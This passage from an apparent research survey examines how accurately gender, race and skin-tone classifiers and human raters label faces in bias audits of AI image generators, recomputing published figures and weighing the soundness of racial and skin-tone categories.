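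For men, accuracy stayed high whatever the attribute with DeepFace (at least 98.5%) and FairFace (at least 99.7%), but ranged from 72.5% to 98.8% with InsightFace. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) reported that InsightFace labelled men more accurately when the attribute was negative, the reverse of the pattern for women. An unhappy or unattractive face seems to make the label "man" more likely, which lowers accuracy for women and raises it for men.

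*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested 4,000 generated faces for each of six emotions, with gender, race and age in the prompt. FairFace correctly labelled between 97% and 100% of the women. Errors that small can't explain the study's finding that negative emotions shift the faces towards men. But these figures pool eight generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. If FairFace misread 11.3% of the women from that generator, its worst result in Doh and colleagues' study, and none from the other seven, the pooled figure would still be 98.6%, so an auditor who uses only one generator needs the figure for that generator.

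### Whose mistakes they are

Doh and colleagues treated the gender in the prompt as the correct label and don't report asking people whether the faces looked like women's. If a prompt for an unhappy woman produced a face that most people would take for a man's, the label "man" would be correct for an audit, and the error would have occurred in image generation.

FairFace's results limit how often the generator can have drawn a man instead of a woman. FairFace labelled 91.3% of the unhappy women from version 2.1 as women, while DeepFace labelled 11.3% of the same faces as women. At least 80% of the faces must therefore have been labelled "woman" by FairFace and "man" by DeepFace. FairFace was trained on crowd workers' judgments and seldom labels a man as a woman, so most of those 80% probably did look like women. That leaves at most around 9% of the faces where the generator could have drawn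 a man, and FairFace may have mislabelled some of those.

InsightFace recognised two of the 200 unhappy Black women from version 3.5 as women. FairFace was at least 88.7% accurate for every negative attribute with this generator, so it made at most 68 mistakes on 600 women. Even if all 68 were on Black women, it would have recognised 132 of the 200. FairFace therefore correctly labelled most of the women InsightFace got wrong.

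The images still contribute to the errors, because a classifier can respond to features that have little to do with what viewers see. The same DeepFace classifier was 51.1% accurate on neutral women from the older generator and 76.5% accurate on those from the newer one. Doh and colleagues noticed that "unhappy" women from version 3.5 look older and less groomed and wear no make-up. *My Kind of Woman* (2024), an earlier paper led by Doh, found much the same in generated "unattractive" women, who also tended to have neutral or downturned expressions.

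Make-up may matter most. A 2018 study by Muthukumar and others, cited by Doh and colleagues in 2025, found that gender classifiers rely heavily on eye and lip make-up to recognise women. If a generator leaves the make-up out, the classifier loses its main clue, while a human viewer would still see a woman. This is plausible but untested for these faces. Doh and colleagues call for an experiment that separates the effects of age, expression and make-up, which the 2026 study doesn't include. Asking a few people to label the 600 unhappy women would be a cheap way to begin.

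These results matter for audits that rely on DeepFace, such as Gupta and Brown's audit of Stable Diffusion. They found that 76.4% of the people were men, and argue that only a one-sided error "of an implausible magnitude" could explain away this result. Doh and colleagues found an error of that kind, with DeepFace missing about half of the neutral women from version 2.1. However, Gupta and Brown's check by hand supports their main result. They found two wrong labels among the 50 they checked, and would have found about 12 if DeepFace had missed half of the women in their images. The check is too small to show whether the errors are concentrated in particular occupations.

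### Earlier tests on photographs

Gender classifiers were less accurate for women before anyone used them on generated images. The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial classifiers on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The study used these countries partly because women hold many seats there and partly to get a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist determined each politician's Fitzpatrick skin type. The gender labels came from names, titles such as Ms or Mr, and the photographs.

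The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The portraits had steady lighting, similar poses, and neutral or smiling expressions, which make labelling easier.

Earlier tests had not revealed the problem because they included so few darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of the people in Adience, a common benchmark for gender classification. Misclassifying 34.7% of them would lower overall accuracy by only about 2.6 percentage points on Adience, but by 7.4 points on Buolamwini and Gebru's set, where they made up 21.3%. A validation set of generated images can hide such errors in the same way if the generator rarely produces Black women.

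According to Balestri, a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies named in the study had updated their systems after the results were published and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. However, most auditors today use other products. DeepFace, a popular open-source program, scored 81.5% on the Chicago Face Database in a 2026 test, getting the gender of almost one person in five wrong on standardised photographs.

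Later work has also questioned whether skin tone is the cause. *My Kind of Woman* reports research in which skin type did not seem to determine how accurate gender classification was, which fits the evidence about make-up. Doh and colleagues' results leave the cause unclear, because DeepFace and InsightFace were least accurate on Black women but also very inaccurate on unhappy women in general. Race and grooming may both affect accuracy, and an image generator may link the two in the faces it produces.

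### Androgynous and non-binary people

Nearly all of these programs offer only two gender labels. Buolamwini and Gebru called this a "reductionist view of gender" and noted that the companies didn't document whether the labels referred to gender identity or biological sex. In 2019, Scheuerman and colleagues tested commercial services on photographs grouped by their gender hashtags. According to the summary in *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), the services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary genders at all.

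In *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020), the accuracy of a two-gender classifier fell to 51.67% on a test set that included non-binary people. Part of this drop follows from the design, because a classifier with only two labels gets every non-binary person wrong, so its accuracy depends on how many of them the test set contains. The researchers then trained a version with a third category on 1,019 photographs of non-binary people.

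A third gender category, such as "non-binary", makes sense for photographs of real people, who can state their gender. Generated faces have no stated gender, and "non-binary" doesn't describe a particular look, although a face can look androgynous enough that viewers disagree about its gender or can't tell. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* therefore reports its results as shares of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces. This wording is more accurate, but every face still has to go into one of the two groups.

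The results then count androgynous faces as men or women. Suppose a generator draws 40 people who look like men, 40 who look like women and 20 who look androgynous (invented numbers). If the classifier labels 15 of the androgynous people "man" and five "woman", the audit reports 55% men and 45% women. A reader would see a slight bias towards men and not learn that a fifth of the people looked androgynous. The direction of that bias depends on where the classifier sets the boundary between "man" and "woman". The errors that Doh and colleagues found suggest that DeepFace would label many androgynous faces "man".

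Vision-language models can be given labels beyond female and male, but they rarely use them. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used InternVL2-8B to label 5,675,715 people in generated images as female, male, nonbinary or unclear. The model labelled 332 of them nonbinary, about one in 17,000, which was too few to analyse.

The researchers also checked a sample of the 302,829 images in which the model had found nobody with a recognisable gender, in case non-binary people were hidden among them. They found people in shadow, blurred or tiny figures, body parts, infants and nonhuman creatures. The generators may hardly ever draw people who look androgynous, which would agree with *Beyond the Prompt*. But InternVL2-8B may also underuse the non-binary label, and the study has no images that people had judged androgynous to test this.

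A better classifier would not solve this, since no correct label exists for it to learn. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* instead recommends audits carried out with non-binary communities. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) took a step in that direction. It examined how generators depict people who are not cisgender, a group that in the paper includes trans, non-binary and agender people, and how members of those communities would like to be represented. Such a study can identify demeaning or sexualised images, which a count of men and women would miss.

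## Error rates of race labels

Most gender labellers use two categories, but race labellers use four to seven, and the choice of categories can change the measured error rate as much as the choice of program does. Two studies from 2026 tested FairFace on race and found accuracies between 79% and 96%. The first four rows of the table come from *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* and the last from Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön.

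| Test images | Number | Groups | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of real people | 739 | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Latino | 86.6% | 70.0% |
| The same photographs | 739 | White, Black, Asian, Others | 90.0% | 79.7% |
| Generated portraits | 40,000 | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Latino | 78.9% | 75.8% |
| The same portraits | 40,000 | White, Black, Asian, Others | 87.9% | 80.2% |
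| Generated face crops | 1,832 | White, Black, Asian, Indian | 95.7% | 87.7% |

### Merging the difficult groups

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* first used five race groups. On the photographs, FairFace did much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the rest. Because these errors could carry over into the audit, the paper merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one group called "Others" and scored the tests again.

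Merging the Indian and Latino groups changed how FairFace's labels were scored but did not improve the classifier. An Indian face labelled "Latino" counted as an error when there were five groups and as correct after the merger. On the generated portraits, the new scoring turned about 3,600 errors into correct answers, or 22% of all the Indian and Latino faces in the test.

The test prompts named only the five original groups, so the accuracy figures for "Others" include no faces generated as Middle Eastern. The figures therefore don't measure how often FairFace labels Middle Eastern faces White, an error that matters to an audit because it raises the White share.

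Merging also limits what the audit can find. If a generator replaced Latino people with Indian people, the share of "Others" would stay the same. In the audit, that share fell by 9.9 percentage points when the prompt asked for a surprised person and rose by 4.7 points for an angry one. The researchers decline to interpret these changes because they can't tell which of the three groups caused them.

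### The October 2026 check

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also used four groups, but their fourth was Indian rather than "Others". They left out Latino and Middle Eastern people because earlier work had found that classifiers often confuse them with other groups. FairFace labelled race correctly for 95.7% of their test faces, CLIP for 95.3% and DeepFace for 87.7%.

FairFace's 95.7% accuracy is higher than the 87.9% it scored on the generated portraits, largely because the higher figure leaves out the faces that are hardest to label. As an invented example, suppose that one in ten of the people a generator draws for "a doctor" looks Latino or Middle Eastern to most viewers. FairFace could not label any of them correctly with only these four groups, so even if it kept its 95.7% accuracy on everyone else, it would be right about only 86% of the doctors.

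The meaning of the DeepFace figure also depends on how the researchers counted the 7.5% of faces that DeepFace labelled as something outside the four groups. If they counted these faces as errors, DeepFace put about 5% of all faces in the wrong group. If they excluded them, it put about 12% of the remaining faces in the wrong group.

### Do people confuse the same groups?

FairFace's poor results for Latino and Indian faces could be a weakness that a better program would fix. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested this with 19 volunteers, who each saw 300 generated faces in random order, 50 for each of six groups. The eight generators in the audit had made the faces from prompts that named a race, and that race counted as the correct answer. The volunteers gave their first impression by pressing one of seven buttons, one for each group and one for "other".

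They identified 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the White faces. They often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. They labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and Latino faces "Middle Eastern" about as often as "Latino".

The volunteers took 15 minutes on average, or three seconds per face, which suits a study of first impressions. The weaker point is the reference label, which is the group named in the prompt. The researchers observed that some generators, such as Hunyuan and Stable Diffusion 3.5, drew Indian people who looked much like their Latino people, so a volunteer could read such a picture correctly and still be marked wrong. The study therefore shows that viewers often don't see the intended group, but not how much of that comes from the generators and how much from similarities between the groups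 themselves.

The researchers also measured how far the groups overlap inside FairFace. Before it chooses a label, FairFace turns each face into a list of numbers. They averaged these lists to find the centre of each group, and then compared the distance between two centres with the spread of faces around them:

S = d(μ₁, μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two centres, d is the cosine distance between them, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical distances of faces from their own group's centre. An S below 1 means the two centres are closer together than a typical face is to its own centre. S was between 5.96 and 7.02 for White, Black and Asian faces, and between 0.11 and 0.48 for Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces.

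The researchers take this as further evidence that the problem isn't specific to FairFace. But all the numbers in this test came from FairFace, so they can only show that FairFace separates the groups badly, and even that seems overstated. In the test on 40,000 portraits, FairFace made 8,424 errors when using five groups. If all of them had been on Indian or Latino faces, FairFace would still have labelled 7,576 of those 16,000 faces correctly, compared with about 3,600 that it put in the wrong group within "Others". So when it placed one of these faces in "Others", it chose the right group at least two times in three. S can miss such differences because it combines all the numbers in the list, while a classifier needs only a few on which the groups differ.

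A classifier trained on photographs from the web did much better on these groups. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a version of CLIP fine-tuned to label race, which was 87.3% accurate overall. It correctly labelled 91% of Latino people and 92% of Middle Eastern people, and when it used either label, it was right about 92% of the time. It did worst on East Asian and Southeast Asian people, often confusing the two groups.

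These results don't transfer directly to generated portraits. The researchers excluded images marked "disagreement" from the training data, though they kept them for validation. Web photographs may also contain clues, such as clothing or a street sign, that a plain portrait lacks. The results are still evidence against the claim in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* that no classifier could reliably separate Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces.

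### Different programs make different mistakes

Vision-language models differ in which races they confuse, so auditors can't compare race percentages obtained with different models. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several question-answering models, including some that refine a whole answer in steps instead of writing it word by word. One of these, LaViDa-Dream, labelled 63% of Latino faces and 84% of Southeast Asian faces "East Asian". LaViDa-LLaDA, which was trained by the same process, tended to mislabel people as Indian or White.

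A third model, MMaDA-MixCoT, labelled none of the Latino faces correctly in images cropped tightly around the face. An auditor who used it on similar crops would report almost no Latino people, even for a generator that drew hundreds of them.

LLaVA-1.5-7B, a more conventional model in the same test, labelled 73% of Southeast Asian faces "East Asian". If OpenAI's labeller made the same error often, that would help explain the 0% Southeast Asian share that OpenAI reported for two of its image generators.

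Gemini 2.5 Flash errs in the other direction, labelling more images Hispanic than either of the two human raters in Mucher and colleagues' study, including many that the raters considered White. Of the disagreements over the Hispanic label, 59% were between Hispanic and White and 33% between Hispanic and Asian. Agreement on this label among the model and the two raters was low (kappa 0.463), well below the figure for race as a whole, and the raters often disagreed with each other too.

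The audit used those labels to find that Imagen 4 Fast drew more Hispanic people than census data would predict when prompts named a place. Mucher and colleagues used Gemini to label the images from all three generators, so a general tendency to overuse the Hispanic label wouldn't explain why only Imagen had a consistent surplus. But it does make the size of that surplus doubtful, and some of the people Gemini labels Hispanic would otherwise be counted as White.

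### What a recall of 0.70 to 0.80 implies for the White share

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that White faces made up 49.0% of the images when the prompt named no emotion and 81.4% when it asked for a disgusted person, while Asian faces fell from 26.3% to 2.1%. The researchers also tested FairFace on emotional faces generated from prompts that named the race. It labelled at most 2% of the Asian faces as White, so mislabelled Asian faces can't explain the rise in White faces.

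FairFace's recall for White faces, meaning the share of them that it labelled White, was much lower than the overall accuracy suggests. It ranged from 0.70 for happy faces to 0.80 for disgusted ones. The observed White share depends on recall as follows:

observed White share = r × w + f × (1 − w)

Here w is the true share of White faces, r is the recall for White faces, and f is the share of other faces that FairFace labels White. If r is 0.80 and f is lower, the share of faces labelled White can't exceed 80%, even if every face is White. The published 81.4% is above this limit.

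Dividing the published White share of disgusted faces by FairFace's recall for White people gives 102%, so this recall figure can't be used to adjust that share. Sampling error in the recall could explain the small excess over 100%, but only if nearly all of the disgusted faces were White. More probably, FairFace recognised White people more often in the audit than in the test. The test spread its prompts evenly over five age groups, from children to people over 60, while the generators drew mostly adults when the prompt gave no age.

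Recall for White faces was lower when they were happy (0.70) than when they were angry (0.72) or disgusted (0.80), so FairFace seems to inflate the White count under negative emotions, although the researchers conclude from these figures that it doesn't. If a generator drew 1,000 happy White people and 1,000 disgusted White people, FairFace would label about 700 of the happy ones and 800 of the disgusted ones White, so the White share would seem to rise although it hadn't changed.

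However, the effect is too small to overturn the result. If recall for faces with no stated emotion was as low as 0.70, an increase to 0.80 would raise the observed White share from 49% to 56%, which is seven of the 32 points. The other 25 would most likely come from a real change in whom the generators draw.

FairFace's misses also affect the comparison with the world population, which the researchers put at about 11% White. If FairFace misses a fifth or more of the White faces and labels few others White, the true share of White faces in the images is higher than reported, so low recall doesn't weaken the finding that these generators draw too many White people. That finding would be in doubt only if FairFace labelled a large part of the other groups White. Latino faces are the most likely source of that error because some of them look much like the White ones.

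### Did three generators draw no Latino physicians?

Lee and colleagues reported that three of the five image generators they tested produced no Latino physicians, while Latino people make up 7% of physicians in the United States. The table shows how many of each generator's 200 images received each label.

| Generator | White | Black | Asian | Latino | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 180 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
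| Imagine AI Art Generator | 190 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Jasper Art | 108 | 57 | 29 | 0 | 6 |
| Midjourney | 158 | 24 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Runway | 184 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two people assigned the labels in Lee and colleagues' study, so the error rates of FairFace and Gemini don't apply. The best available guide is how often other people recognise Latino faces. When students in Osanami Törngren and colleagues' study labelled photos of Latino people, those in the United States matched the person's own label 52% of the time, and those in Japan 33%. If the 19 volunteers chose "Middle Eastern" for generated Latino faces about as often as "Latino", as reported, they labelled fewer than half of those faces "Latino". Lee and colleagues' raters had no "Middle Eastern" option, which may have led them to choose "Latino" more often, but also "White" or "other".

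Suppose one of the three generators drew Latino physicians 7% of the time and raters recognised 52% of them. The chance that raters would label none of its 200 images Latino is (1 − 0.07 × 0.52)^200, or about 0.06%. If raters recognised 33%, the chance would still be only about 0.9%. Labels of this quality therefore support the claim that these generators drew a smaller share of Latino physicians than the profession has.

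A count of zero Latino labels in 200 images doesn't support the claim that the generators drew no Latino physicians. Even if the labels were perfect, the true share could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That limit rises to 2.9% if raters recognise 52% of Latino faces, and to 4.5% if they recognise 33%. Five or six of the 190 Imagine physicians labelled White could have been people whom many viewers would see as Latino.

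These calculations treat each image as independent. But image generators often repeat a similar face, and raters who misread it once will probably misread it every time, so the true limits are somewhat wider. The differences among the generators are also uncertain, since zero for Jasper Art and four for DALL-E 2 could easily come from chance, without any labelling errors.

A stronger result in the same table received no more attention. Imagine and Runway produced no physicians labelled Asian, although 21% of the profession is Asian. The volunteers recognised 96% of Asian faces, so labelling errors are much less likely to explain this result. However, Lee and colleagues' Asian group includes South Asian people, whom the volunteers often confused with other groups. Some South Asian physicians may have been labelled White, but hardly enough to explain the whole gap.

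### Are racial categories sound enough to use?

An error rate presupposes a correct answer, and some researchers doubt that race labels have one. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that race is a fact about a person's place in society and that its categories have changed with politics, so racial statistics reflect no stable "ground truth".

*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) provides the strongest empirical evidence that the same race label can mean different things in different datasets. Khan and Fu took four datasets of labelled faces, including FairFace, that all sort people into White, Black, Asian and Indian or South Asian. They trained a classifier on each dataset, expecting it to learn that dataset's rules for assigning race. The four classifiers should agree about any given face if the labels mean the same thing in every dataset,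 but the one trained on BFW matched 90% of the labels in BFW's own test set and only 64% of FairFace's.

Khan and Fu tested whether the disagreement came from a shortage of training faces by splitting each dataset into thirds and training a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets did, although they were trained on far fewer faces. This suggests that race was assigned by different rules in different datasets. In the two datasets with many photographs of each person, the classifiers repeatedly disagreed about some people while agreeing on others.

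Agreement was highest for Black faces, with an average kappa of 0.78, followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.645) and White (0.615). The lowest single kappa was 0.44, for White faces in FairFace. This is a problem for audits, because they usually report the White share first.

Khan and Fu then collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, with 27 to 49 faces per group. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), and strongly about Gambians (0.89). They agreed much less about Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Balochi of western South Asia (0.35). The sets are small, and many of the pictures show athletes and politicians, but the gaps are large. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets define each race partly by a stereotype, so the classifiers agree mainly on people who fit it.

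The volunteers scored 97% on Black faces, but a generator asked for a "Black" person may draw the kind of face that every dataset calls Black. If so, the score is weak evidence of how well they would label a doctor with Ethiopian features whom a generator draws without being told the race.

Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) object to race categories themselves in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that racial taxonomies in machine learning come from the United States and don't apply globally, particularly in Europe, where people seldom use race categories. They say the taxonomies also erase mixed-race people and reinforce the outdated idea that races have fixed essences. They want research on discrimination to move beyond categorical variables.

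One proposal is to have software group people by similarity and use those groups instead of race. Alex Hanna and three co-authors reject this in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), arguing that race is socially constructed but still has power, and that people will interpret a race-like measure as race anyway. Luccioni and colleagues' 24 clusters of generated faces have the same problem, because readers will want to know which clusters look Black.

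Khan and Fu criticize the categories but cite another argument from Hanna and colleagues, that a person's perceived race affects how they fare. This argument is especially strong for generated images, because the people in them have no race beyond what viewers perceive. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, when the prompt named no emotion, SANA drew no Black people in 1,000 portraits, Hunyuan drew one, Kolors three and Proteus nine. Black people make up 16.9% of the world population by the researchers' estimate. A label that viewers agree on 97% of the time is easily good enough to detect such a large shortfall, and nobody could have reported it without a category for Black people.

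That reply is weaker for the people in "Others". The researchers describe their four groups as a measurement device and acknowledge that the groups can't show whether a generator leaves out Latino, Indian or Middle Eastern people, who together make up a substantial part of humanity. One of the researchers, Nuria Oliver, also co-wrote the position paper against such categories.

Auditors could keep the finer categories but let a face count partly toward more than one. If nine of 19 viewers call a face Latino and eight call it Middle Eastern, the audit can count it as 9/19 of a Latino face and 8/19 of a Middle Eastern one. Gisselbaek and colleagues did something similar when they counted every reviewer's answer for their images of anaesthesiologists. This method keeps the viewers' disagreement in the results, but it needs several viewers per image and still depends on which groups they can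 choose from.

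## Error rates of skin-tone labels

Some audits avoid disputes over race categories by labelling skin tone instead. An auditor can place a face on a scale from light to dark without deciding whether it looks Latino or Middle Eastern. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that labelled skin tone. They found that researchers had adopted skin tone as a more objective label than race. But only nine of the papers described how they assigned the labels, analysed the labels' uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone.

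Measuring skin tone can also show differences that race labels hide. Mucher and colleagues measured the lightness of skin in their images on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Among people whom Gemini labelled Black, the average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast.

Skin-tone labels don't identify racial groups. If a generator replaced its East Asian people with White people of the same complexion, the results of a skin-tone audit would not change. Census and workforce figures record race but not skin tone, so auditors also have no obvious population to compare the images with. Some use an even spread across the tones as their target, although no real population is spread that way.

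### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in the 1970s to classify how easily patients receiving ultraviolet treatment burned or tanned. It began with four types, and he later added two darker ones to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. The scale was not designed for assigning types by colour alone, but auditors have to use it that way for generated images because the people in them have no history of burning or tanning.

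The Fitzpatrick scale is coarse. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,750 people to rate their own skin and measured it with a calibrated colour meter. Skin lightness ranged from about 30 to 70. One step covered 14.7 units of lightness on the Fitzpatrick scale and 7.4 on the Monk scale. How the Fitzpatrick types are grouped also matters. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) studied how the grouping affects software that classifies skin lesions, and recommended that fairness research move to another scale.

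Google released the Monk scale, named after the sociologist Ellis Monk, in 2022. It has ten colours, available both as flat swatches and as shaded spheres, and how Monk selected them is not public. Cook and colleagues compared it with a scale they had built from colour-meter readings. They found that the Monk scale's five lightest swatches matched the measured skin of the people who chose them less closely than the other scale's swatches did.

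### Measuring tone from pixels

Software can also measure the colour of the skin directly. It finds the skin in the picture, averages the pixels and converts the result to CIELAB, a colour system with three numbers: L* for lightness, a* for red against green, and b* for yellow against blue. One common summary is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

A higher angle means lighter skin. The formula leaves out a*, so it ignores how red the skin is. The other common method picks the swatch k with the smallest colour distance:

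ΔE_k = √((L* − L*_k)² + (a* − a*_k)² + (b* − b*_k)²)

Some programs calculate the distance from red, green and blue values instead. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of nine image generators, found that this method assigns a disproportionate number of faces to Monk tones 5 and 6, because those tones lie far from their neighbours in that colour space. In one set of examples, it labelled most of the faces tone 6.

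Lighting is the larger difficulty, because a pixel records the light as well as the skin. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, point out that a person of Monk tone 10 can look like tone 3 under intense light. They tested stone, an existing pixel-based program, on ordinary photographs. It chose the right tone 12% of the time and came within one tone 28% of the time. Random guessing would score 10% and 28%.

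Generated portraits often have warm, cinematic lighting. Balestri tried to correct for this in 3,200 images before measuring skin tone. The program evened out the contrast, took the brightest background pixels as white and adjusted the whole picture to match. It then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, sorted the remaining pixels into four colour clusters, and averaged the largest ones. The colour correction helps when the background is actually white or grey, but with a sunset or a yellow wall it could shift the skin colour in the wrong direction.

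Make-up can also distort skin-tone labels, because the program measures skin that may have blush or contouring on it. For the prompt "a person", images from Google's generator averaged 5.14 on the Monk scale and OpenAI's averaged 3.52, although DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people from each generator White. But 94% of the people from Google's generator were women, against 29% from OpenAI's, and Balestri noticed that the women often wore visible blush. Make-up may therefore explain some of the gap in average skin tone.

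Mucher and colleagues kept the continuous measurements because they found neighbouring Monk tones hard to separate by sampling colours. Their ID-style prompts reduced variation in lighting, but they still list shadows as a source of error. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) notes that the colours of the Monk swatches were defined under uncalibrated lighting, which may add to the difficulty.

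### How people label skin tone

Lighting affects people's skin-tone ratings much less than it affects pixel averages. Cook and colleagues showed about 1,500 raters photographs of eight people, each photographed with three cameras. One camera made faces 21.7 units darker than another did, or about two and a half Monk tones at 8.5 units per tone, but the raters' answers differed by less than a third of a tone.

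The same experiment found a racial bias in human ratings that pixel measurements don't have. When a Black and a White person had the same measured lightness, raters placed the Black person about 2.1 Monk tones darker, and raters of every race did this. The photographs showed only eight people, but the effect is very large on a ten-point scale. A human skin-tone label in an audit therefore already includes a judgment about race. That may be acceptable if the aim is to record what viewers see, but it means an auditor can't avoid judgments about race by having people label skin tone instead.

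In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) studied whether people in different countries use the Monk scale the same way. They created MST-E, the set of photographs that Maurya and colleagues later used. Photographers took all the pictures of each person within four hours, under varied lighting, and Monk approved the reference tones.

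In the first test, five professional photographers in India and five in the United States labelled well-lit images, then labelled harder ones a week later. The two groups' labels differed significantly on three images. For one person pictured, the photographers in India mostly chose tones 3 to 5, and those in the United States mostly chose tones 5 to 7. With so few photographers, this is only weak evidence that labels differ between the two countries.

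In the second test, five trained annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled each image. Annotators within a country agreed well, but labels differed systematically between countries. The median of all 25 labels was still within one tone of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people, and on average it was 0.78 tones away in both good and poor light. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings for a difficult image, two from each of five regions, whereas most audits collect two or three.

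Later work found that exact agreement is uncommon even with careful instructions. Matias and colleagues gave annotators a ten-page protocol that told them to ignore race and lighting. For 1,000 people, 100 per tone, annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was still 0.935, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Alpha is so high because the sample covered the whole scale evenly. If the annotators who were more than one tone apart were exactly two apart, the average squared difference was 0.97. Chance would give 16.5 on an even spread of ten tones, so alpha is 1 − 0.97 / 16.5, or 0.94. Portraits in an audit usually cluster around a few tones. If the labels had a variance of 0.67, as they did in one group of Maurya and colleagues' portraits, chance would give only 1.34, and the same disagreements would reduce alpha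 to about 0.27. A high alpha from a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of how well raters would agree on an audit's images.

How an auditor presents the scale also affects the labels. In an experiment with 165 people, Barrett and colleagues found that agreement changed with the order of the tones and with whether the picture showed a face. Cook and colleagues found that people rating their own skin chose a tone 0.7 steps lighter when the Monk scale was on a white background than when it was on grey, so the background colour alone could change an audit's result.

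### GPT-5 mini against 60 people

Maurya and colleagues studied whether image generators give lighter skin to people described as rich. They first tested three vision-language models on MST-E and compared them with volunteers recruited through QR codes at the Technical University of Munich. About 210 people started the survey, and the 60 who finished each labelled 108 images.

The mean error is the average distance from the reference tone. Band accuracy is the share of images placed in the correct band, either light (1–3), fair (4–6) or dark (7–10). Kappa uses the same bands. The last column gives exact matches as a share of usable answers.

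| Labeller | Mean error in tones | Band accuracy | Kappa | Exact tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.928 | 81.05% | 0.714 | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.979 | 79.23% | 0.687 | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.353 | 71.47% | 0.571 | 19.0% |
| Best volunteer | 1.20 | 72.22% | 0.60 | 37.0% |
| Average volunteer | 1.46 | 58.98% | 0.34 | 25.6% |
| Worst volunteer | 1.60 | 51.85% | 0.20 | 19.4% |

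GPT-5 mini beat the best volunteer in the first three columns, but the best volunteer chose the exact tone slightly more often. Maurya and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5 mini won on every measure they report is therefore incorrect. The volunteers were also a weak benchmark, since they were single, probably untrained raters. The median of Schumann and colleagues' 25 trained annotators was 0.78 tones from the reference, which is closer than GPT-5 mini's 0.93, though that figure comes from a smaller selection of the images. GPT-5 mini looks more accurate than a single volunteer and somewhat less accurate than a panel of trained annotators.

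GPT-5 mini then labelled 2,515 portraits from three generators. The prompts asked for an ID photograph of a person with one of 210 occupations, either "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". Half of the prompts also asked for no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background. For this stage, the researchers counted tones 1 to 5 as light and 6 to 10 as dark.

| Generator | Light, high income | Light, low income | Mean tone, high income | Mean tone, low income |
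|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100.0% | 83.7% | 2.88 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 97.9% | 59.7% | 3.52 | 5.13 |
| Grok 2 Image | 91.4% | 65.0% | 4.26 | 5.06 |

For Grok, the mean tones of the two income groups differ by 0.79, less than GPT-5 mini's mean error. The result can still hold, because errors in random directions mostly cancel out over hundreds of portraits, and a steady tendency to choose darker tones would affect both groups. The result would be in doubt if the errors depended on the prompt. For example, a generator might draw poorer people in dimmer light or with weathered skin, and GPT-5 mini might then label them darker than a viewer would.

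### Does the test carry over to generated faces?

The MST-E test has 1,515 images but only 19 people, or about 80 pictures per person. If GPT-5 mini misjudged one person's tone, it would probably repeat the mistake in most of that person's pictures. With about two people per tone, the test can't show whether GPT-5 mini is reliable for a given tone or only for those two people.

The test was harder than the audit in one respect, because it included poor lighting, odd poses and face masks, while the generated portraits faced the camera, but it may have been easier in others. Matias and colleagues trained a program, SkinToneNet, on their own photographs and tested it on several other collections. It came within one tone for 86% of the MST-E images but only 70% and 71% of the images in two other collections of photographs. Because accuracy varied this much between collections of real photographs,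 a score from one of them may not hold for generated faces.

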